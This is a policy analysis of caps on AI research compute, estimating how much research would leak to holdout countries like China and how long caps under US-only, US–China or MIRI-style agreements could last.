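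To find where adding agents stops helping, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making it cheaper to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If progress levelled off at a few hundred agents, a holdout with one modest data centre could keep up with almost anyone on problems of that kind. If progress kept rising into the hundreds of thousands of agents, the number of chips would matter much more, and so would the difference between a 5% limit and a 15% one.

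## Whether displaced research could move to holdouts

Most of the research a cap stopped inside the coalition would probably not move to holdouts in the first year or two, because holdouts don't have enough chips. China could take up more of it than any other holdout, but a strict cap on the leading American developers would remove more compute from research than China had in total at the end of 2025. Far more could move if chipmakers sold holdouts some of the new chips meant for coalition members, or if the cap let American companies continue their research in their own data centres abroad.

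### The leakage rate

When one country limits its emissions, some polluting production tends to move to countries without a limit. Climate economists call this carbon leakage, and their way of measuring it works for AI research too:

leakage rate = rise in research compute outside the coalition caused by the cap ÷ fall inside it

If the five leading American developers used half their compute for research at the end of 2025, a 5% limit would have cut their research compute by 90%, or about 2.75 million H100-equivalents. If holdouts responded by moving 550,000 H100-equivalents into research, the leakage rate would be 20%, and the world's research compute would fall by 2.2 million instead of 2.75 million. At a leakage rate of 100%, the cap would shift research to holdouts without reducing the world's research compute.

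Leakage includes only the increase in holdouts' research that the cap causes. If holdouts do no more research than they would have done without the cap, the leakage rate is zero, even though their share of the world's research goes up.

### What studies of carbon leakage found

Economists study carbon leakage by simulating a policy in advance or by measuring what companies did after it started. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both kinds of study for schemes that require companies to hold permits for their emissions. In 25 simulation studies, the leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025) gives 13–25% as the average range.

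Estimates from observed trade tend to be lower. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Its median estimate of the leakage rate is about 3% and its average is 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies.

The studies of past behaviour that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that carbon permit schemes had no significant effect on international trade in goods, but a clear effect on investment. Companies set up more subsidiaries in places without one, even in response to China's regional pilots, where the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. The trade result is less reassuring than it looks, because European governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits.

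Electricity may be the closest parallel to AI research. One simulation of California's scheme put leakage at 45%, mostly through power bought from neighbouring states. Those states' power stations were already connected to California's grid, much as foreign data centres are connected to the internet. But while a power station can increase its output by burning more gas, a data centre can run more AI researchers only if it has idle chips or takes chips from other work.

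The simulations also suggest that larger coalitions leak less, with a leakage rate about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions covered. The world's 38 emissions trading systems together cover about 23% of emissions, while the United States alone has 72% of AI compute. This is a reason to expect less leakage from an AI cap than from a typical carbon scheme, though nobody has measured leakage from an AI cap.

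### The argument that research would move

The argument has five premises:

- Holdouts have spare chips.
- They can add more chips quickly.
- They can get good enough models and staff.
- Someone will pay for the research.
- The coalition can't stop the transfer.

Spare chips and new chips are alternatives, so only one of those premises has to hold. The argument needs all of the others.

### Does China have spare chips?

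Stories about empty Chinese data centres have been common for years. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported that many of the centres were idle for lack of demand, and cited an official estimate that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing capacity. That estimate covers ordinary processors, though, and demand for AI has grown greatly since 2024.

China was short of AI compute by spring 2026. Its daily use of AI models passed 140 trillion tokens in March, up more than 40% since the end of 2025, according to an official figure in Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real*. In April, three leading Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, had outages, rationed their services and raised prices because they lacked compute, according to Caixin Global's *Computing shortage forces Chinese AI firms to ration services* (2026). The price of renting an H100 in China has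 reportedly risen 20%–30% since October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. Companies probably wouldn't pay that much more to rent an H100 if good alternatives were idle.

China's data-centre vacancy rates remain high, but they measure empty space rather than idle chips. Everlyn and colleagues found in September 2026 that the country had both too much data-centre space and too little AI capacity. Developers had built much of the space before the AI boom, for many small tenants.

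Some of China's older or poorly supported chips are surely idle, but probably less than a tenth of its stock is free. The table shows the leakage rate if China moved different fractions of its chips into research. The right-hand column assumes that the five American companies tripled their compute in 2026. In that case, the cap would now remove about 8.3 million H100-equivalents from research, while China has about 3 million.

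| Fraction of China's chips moved into research | Leakage rate, end of 2025 | Leakage rate, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 7% | 4% |
| Half | 36% | 18% |
| All | 73% | 36% |

The bottom row is an upper bound that China could not reach, because some of its chips already do research and can't be added again. Even moving half would mean shutting down services that people use every day, such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users. A company with customers would not do that, though a government might if it thought it was in a decisive race.

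If the United States adopted the cap alone, every other country would be a holdout. Together, those countries had about 5.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using a tenth of that compute for displaced research would give a leakage rate of 20%, though most of its owners have never trained a frontier model.

### How quickly could holdouts build?

China builds data centres quickly and already has empty ones. The Gulf states and Europe have better access to chips, but would have to build data centres to house them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large data centre takes from project approval to first operation. The last column shows when a project approved in January 2027 in response to a cap would start operating, by their estimates.

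| Country | Months to first operation | First chips running |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | November 2028 |
| United States | 24 | January 2029 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | November 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | May 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | July 2030 |

A 100 MW site would then need about another year to reach full capacity. The estimates also leave out the early work of choosing a site and getting permission to use the land.

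These figures are based partly on judgement. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 20 projects in Epoch AI's data, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. They raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, because the data may over-represent unusually fast projects and grid queues are getting longer, and then averaged the two. Other countries had far fewer examples, and the 39 months for a grid-connected site in India is based mainly on two projects by one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in their figures outside the United States, but an error of half a year either way would make little difference here.

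The AI Futures Project thinks an American cap without China could gain at most a year or so. If so, that time would run out before the Gulf or Europe could open any data centre they approved in response. But a holdout could fill a site already under construction with research chips as soon as it was ready, so the relevant capacity in the first two years is whatever holdouts had started building before the cap.

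Holdouts would have to build a lot of data centre capacity to take over all the displaced research. That research would need 2.75 million H100-equivalents, which would use about 2.2 GW at the efficiency of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. This is equivalent to 22 data centres of 100 MW.

### If new chips went to holdouts instead

The limits on existing chips matter much less if holdouts can buy new ones. The world's stock probably grew by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, eleven times the 2.75 million that the cap in the example would have removed from research. Google's TPUs alone would add that 2.75 million in about four months at the rate Broadcom shipped them in its third quarter.

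If the cap had started at the end of 2025, the leakage rate would have depended on how many chips chipmakers then sold to holdouts instead of to coalition members, and on how the holdouts used them.

| New chips redirected to holdouts | Buyers use 15% for research | Buyers use 50% | Buyers use all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1.5 million H100-equivalents) | 8% | 27% | 55% |
| 10% (3 million) | 16% | 55% | 109% |
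| 20% (6 million) | 33% | 109% | 218% |

At a rate above 100%, the world would do more AI research with the cap than without it. These rates compare the redirected chips with the 2.75 million H100-equivalents removed at the start. Without the cap, the American companies would have kept adding research compute, so the amount the cap holds back grows over time. If that amount tripled during the year, the year-end rates would be a third of those in the table.

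How the buyers use the chips matters as much as how many they get. A Gulf cloud company that bought 3 million H100-equivalents would probably rent most of them out to run chatbots and office software. A Chinese frontier developer would use a much larger share for research, but the United States is less willing to sell to it than to any other buyer.

### Would the coalition buy fewer chips?

When some countries cap carbon emissions, their demand for coal and oil falls, which lowers prices and leads countries without a cap to burn more. Similarly, if a cap on research reduced the coalition's demand for chips, chipmakers would look for buyers elsewhere and might lower their prices.

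Companies could still earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum, a company that had split its compute evenly between customers and research would raise the customers' share from 50% to 70%, giving them 40% more compute.

Customer demand could probably absorb the extra 40%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has kept growing by over 100% a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. If the compute they need for customers doubles each year along with revenue, ordinary growth would use up the extra 40% in about six months. Other buyers were short of chips too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that in spring 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and that half the providers surveyed had no H100s or H200s left to rent.

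The adjustment would be harder for Anthropic, which devoted less than a third of its compute spending to serving customers in the first half of 2026. It would have to more than double that share, which would take a little over a year at the same rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the actual growth in its compute spending higher, at fourfold a year.

A limit set as a percentage even gives companies a new reason to buy chips, because their research allowance grows with their total compute.

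This reply is convincing for the first year but less so after that. Companies order chips partly because they expect much better models, and customers pay more each year partly because the models improve. A cap that worked would slow that improvement. Investors might then finance fewer data centres, and chipmakers would have capacity to offer other buyers. Orders would have to fall a lot to free up that capacity, though, because demand far exceeded supply in 2026.

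American companies could also free some chips in China by serving more customers. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were Chinese. If American companies cut their prices to fill their extra capacity, they might win some of those users back. The Chinese companies would then have spare chips for research, but less revenue to pay for it.

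### Models and staff

Holdouts would have little trouble getting models good enough to begin automating research. Chinese developers have released most of their best models openly, so anyone with the chips can run them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) judged the best American models still a step ahead, though the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025. On Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The lag in research ability may be different, but research depends on many of the same coding skills.

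A holdout could also pay to use the coalition's models if the cap exempted all work for outside customers. The research would then run on chips inside the coalition, so the leakage rate as defined here would not include it.

Researchers can move abroad more quickly than chips can. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with little oversight, and industry testimony often predicts a brain drain to places such as Dubai. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports these claims and disputes them, calling the idea of a lawless Chinese AI industry largely a myth. But most of the claims are about the burden of paperwork, and a rule that took away nine-tenths of a laboratory's research compute would give its researchers a much stronger reason to leave.

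Displaced researchers would want chips where they went. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (a round number for illustration), it had an average of about 435 H100-equivalents of research compute per researcher at the end of 2025. A tenth of China's stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, would support about 460 people at that level, with none of it left for the Chinese researchers who are already short of compute. A few hundred experts could still help a holdout a great deal because they would know which methods work. That knowledge would make the holdout's existing chips more productive without adding to the leakage rate, which measures only compute.

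Many researchers would have reasons to stay. The capped companies would still have the best models and a lot of safety research to do, and moving to China is a bigger step for most people than moving from London to California. Researchers who grew up in China are the most likely exception.

### Who would pay?

New data centres with 2.2 GW of capacity would cost about $66 billion at the announced price of Stargate UAE, $30 billion per gigawatt. The same compute would cost about $217 billion at the cost of Huawei's Horinger site, which works out at about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, if Huawei could make that many chips.

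Chinese AI companies earn far too little to pay for this. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2025, every specialised model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Chinese companies have tighter capital and a smaller domestic profit pool than their American rivals, which is one reason they concentrate on cheap models and applications.

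Their parent companies and investors have more money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, $66 billion is about ten months of spending. But in that quarter all three spent more cash than they took in, for the first time on record, so they would have to borrow or cut other projects. ByteDance, which spends more than any of them, could contribute too.

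The Chinese government or a Gulf sovereign wealth fund could afford the whole sum, and their motive would be strategic rather than commercial. For an ordinary investor, an American cap would make AI research abroad more attractive because a foreign laboratory would have a chance to overtake the leaders. But it would also make catching up harder, because the leaders would publish and release fewer advances to copy. Money therefore limits private companies much more than governments, and a shortage of chips would probably stop a determined government before a lack of money did.

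### Can the coalition stop the transfer?

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern inference, points out that domestic rules can't bind a foreign state that runs its own models, or a foreign provider that doesn't sell in the country. The coalition could not ban research in such a state, but could withhold chips and regulate its own companies' operations abroad.

Export controls on chips have a mixed record. Chinese companies responded by renting large numbers of chips in other countries and buying smuggled ones. If all of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were new and went into research, they would equal a leakage rate of 24% in the example, but smugglers took several years to bring in that many. The controls kept smuggling to a small fraction of what Chinese companies would have bought legally. The November 2026 rule could restrict rentals in the same way if the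 government enforces it.

American companies' data centres abroad may be a bigger problem at first than China. At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers' data centres outside the United States held perhaps 7% of the world's AI compute, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is half of what the cap in the example would remove. If the cap applied only to American territory, the companies could serve more of their foreign customers from the United States and use the foreign chips for research. They could do this without spare chips or new buildings, and some could start within weeks. A cap that also applied to American companies' data centres abroad would prevent this.

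A company might then try to leave the United States. Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* Studies of carbon permits in France and Germany found that investment moved abroad more readily in industries with little heavy equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, so in principle they could move too, but a cap that also bound chip owners would still cover the chips they rent from American cloud companies. A relocated company would have to get a million or more H100-equivalents from owners outside the coalition, and few such owners exist.

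If the United States applied the cap to its companies abroad and kept its chip controls, the leakage rate in the first year seems most likely to be 5–20%. It would be near 5% if China found a little spare capacity, and near 20% if all holdouts together moved about a tenth of their chips into research. The rate could exceed 50% under a territorial cap, or under any cap if chipmakers could sell to any buyer.

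Large transfers would also be hard to hide. Running all 2.75 million H100-equivalents of displaced research elsewhere would take as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce, and analysts can spot far smaller data centres from their cooling equipment. A project with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 40 MW and could go unnoticed among ordinary data centres, but it would amount to less than 2% of the displaced research.

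## How fast holdouts could advance while the coalition holds back

Holdouts would continue their own research even if no displaced research moved abroad. Chinese developers are less than a year behind American ones, so a cap on American companies alone would probably last between six months and two or three years before China caught up. A cap that also bound China could last longer, because no other country is close behind.

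### How long China would need to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about 4–8 months in AI capabilities, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic and think a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months.

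The two estimates imply that China would advance as fast as the United States did before the halt if it closes a six-month gap in six months, or half as fast if it needs a year. Across the AI Futures Project's whole range, China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the earlier American pace.

A cap would also slow research less than a halt would. A company with a tenth of its former research compute might keep 20–50% of its speed, depending on how strongly the returns to compute diminish. The table shows how long China would need to close a six-month gap, calculated by dividing the gap by the difference between the two countries' speeds.

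| US speed under the cap, compared with before | If China moves at the earlier US pace | If China moves at half that pace |
|---|---|---|
| None (a halt) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| 32% | 9 months | 33 months |
| 50% | 12 months | never |

The speeds would not stay constant in practice, because Chinese companies are automating their research too, and American companies that kept advancing would give them more to copy. But China's speed matters at least as much as the size of the gap, and that speed depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones.

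### Why a cap would slow followers too

The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to adopt.

Holdouts would also have less to steal. The group says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead later.

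Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it helps much less with getting ahead. A Chinese company that had learned what it could from American models would have to find further improvements itself. China might therefore catch up in a year and then advance slowly.

Parts of the AI Futures Project's proposal would help followers, though. Companies would serve the best public models to more customers, including some who wanted to distil the models, and would have to publish safety research that Chinese developers could read.

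### Evidence from Chinese models

Recent estimates of the gap agree fairly well. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink. Epoch AI's hacking measure gives six to seven months.

The gap in spending is much larger. In congressional testimony in 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the combined $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend that year. Alibaba's planned spending per year is about a ninth of the average for the four US companies.

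Chinese companies have much less money than American ones but stay only months behind, perhaps because copying them is cheap. If so, an American cap would slow China a lot. The other possible explanation is that compute matters less than American companies assume, in which case China could keep advancing without them.

The best-known test case partly supports both views. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The company did not publish its training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, built at a fraction of the compute cost, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. DeepSeek managed this without OpenAI's training method. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked and that answers improved when the model had longer to think, so its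 rivals knew what to aim for. Under a cap, American companies would provide fewer such demonstrations.

DeepSeek's low costs are also easy to exaggerate. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that the widely quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model covers only the final training run. It leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, and a holdout doing original research would have to pay for similar ones.

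Chinese companies make discoveries of their own. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it handles a long text. But nobody has observed how fast Chinese research would go if the American frontier stopped advancing. The estimate of a year is therefore a judgement, and someone who thinks China depends little on American work could reasonably estimate six months.

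### Could better methods make up for fewer chips?

A holdout with few chips could try to find algorithms that need less compute. In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI accepts that this could in the extreme case cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks it would take a "compute-poor rogue state" many years. That estimate does not apply to China, which MIRI expects to join the agreement and which already has about 3 million H100-equivalents.

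A rough calculation shows where "many years" might come from. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after 2.1 years a holdout with a tenth of the coalition's compute could train whatever the coalition could train at the start. But the threefold trend reflects the work of researchers worldwide, who had far more compute than the holdout would, so the last column below assumes that the holdout's pace falls in proportion to the square root of its compute.

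| Holdout's compute, compared with the coalition's | Years needed at the usual pace of progress | Years needed at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1 | 7 |
| A thirtieth | 3.1 | 17 |
| A hundredth | 4.2 | 42 |

The longer times assume that the holdout works alone. If researchers elsewhere kept publishing better algorithms, the holdout could use those too, and the shorter times would be more accurate. AI researchers could also speed up the holdout's work.

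A single breakthrough could save a holdout years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A holdout with a tenth of the coalition's compute would nearly catch up after one discovery of that size.

Much larger gains are possible in principle. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* put the processing power of a human brain at about one petaflop, roughly the same as one H100. On that estimate, a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run the equivalent of more than a million brains if it found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that leaps that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and that a slowdown gives no reason to expect more of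 them. This argument is good for the next few years but weaker for an agreement meant to last decades, because a rare leap would have more time to occur.

### Non-members under MIRI's agreement

MIRI's proposed agreement goes well beyond an inference cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans research that leads towards superintelligence and training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. People could keep using existing models.

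Under MIRI's proposal, countries that stayed out would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, except in unusual cases. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or host the banned research anywhere, so that a laboratory could not avoid the ban by moving. If a country still seemed to be heading for superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then disrupt its project with cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. MIRI also proposes incentives to join, such as access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring.

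Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

The draft would require members to monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, rather than a set percentage of chips. Under the treaty text, members would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared sites. An appendix gives a slower schedule, in which inspectors would start with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 100 by day 100, and take up to two years to cover the smallest.

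A cluster at the limit of 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the largest known in 2025. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same cluster could match the result of that run in about a year by the early 2030s. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

The draft mainly controls training, but Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do much of AI research, governments will have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive inspections. Models now do a growing part of that research, so a version adopted in 2027 would probably need to add an inference cap.

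### Non-members in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's scenario also begins with a deal between the United States and China, but lets AI development continue at an agreed pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put them in data centres that each side's auditors could inspect.

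The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% limits how long the deal can safely last. The group calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute.

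In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the project would have 0.5% as much compute as open research. Because the plan makes all AI research public, the project could use every new algorithm but would get no new chips. The two governments therefore try to make progress depend more on larger training runs than on better algorithms.

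The plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* would leave home computers unmonitored at first. Governments would intervene if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could introduce tradable quotas or require designs that don't work for AI training.

Other countries would eventually join with little or no vote, in return for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. But countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute, twelve times the 1.5% that the plan leaves untracked. Inspectors could not find 98.5% of the world's chips without those countries' help, so the estimate of more than a decade does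 not apply to a US–China cap that leaves them out.

### Objections to the scenario

Friedman makes a similar complaint about politics. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU all have something the deal needs, and they would bargain over exemptions, technology and security guarantees. Friedman also cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that the deal would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. That is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

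*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until one gives way. One of the people behind the scenario replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better institution.

According to the same critique, China might not want the deal, since it may not expect to fall behind. According to the reply, this would indeed weaken China's reasons to sign, but it would also give the United States more reason to. That is fair, but it implies that the two countries are most likely to agree while neither is sure of winning.

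In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, another critic argued that limits on data centres will not be enough if researchers can publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic would restrict publication and let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. The group said it was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would slow holdouts more than transparency would, so the group's preference for openness is a real drawback of its plan.

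### How long each cap could last

The estimates cover very different arrangements, and the longest ones depend on tracking nearly all the world's chips.

| Arrangement | Time gained | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States halts alone | 6 months (Scher and colleagues) to a year (AI Futures Project) | China catches up |
| The United States adopts a cap alone but continues some research | About 7 months to nearly 3 years, if it keeps 20–32% of its speed | China catches up |
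| The United States and China halt, with no enforcement elsewhere | About two years (Scher and colleagues) | The next country catches up |
| The United States and China lead a worldwide agreement that tracks nearly all chips | More than a decade (AI Futures Project), potentially decades (Scher and colleagues) | Hidden chips, better algorithms or a political breakdown |

The third row depends on who comes after the US and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. But *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other countries could build competitive models within a few years by pooling their compute, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up as the frontier advances. A US–China cap would make keeping up easier by slowing the frontier. These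 countries also have ties to much of the top talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, though many presumably work for American companies now. Europe's membership would therefore extend the life of a US–China cap by more than Europe's 5% share of world compute suggests.

If the United States alone adopts a cap, it can drop the cap when China gets close. The AI Futures Project relies on this option. American companies would still have most of the world's AI chips, and could move them from serving customers back to research within days or weeks. In the group's illustrative numbers, the extra time from careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%.

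The option does shorten the pause. Suppose the United States halts with a six-month lead, China advances at half the earlier American pace, and American companies need three months to restart research and training. To keep a two-month lead, the companies must be advancing again by the eighth month, so the government has to decide to restart by the fifth. It would also have to know how good China's best models are. Chinese companies publish most of theirs, but a government project might not.

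Under a US–China agreement, the ability to speed up again is a danger because either country could use it against the other. Both would have kept building data centres, so a country that broke the deal could switch a huge stock of chips to research at once. The AI Futures Project calls this stock "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this stock could cause a fast intelligence explosion where a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one.

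*AI 2040* deals with this by giving the US and China the power to shut down each other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, for example, and their chips would stop working without regular coded permission from China. Friedman thinks these exposed data centres might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. The arrangement would also make it much harder for either country to speed up if a third came close to catching up, so the two would have to agree in advance on what to do about holdouts.
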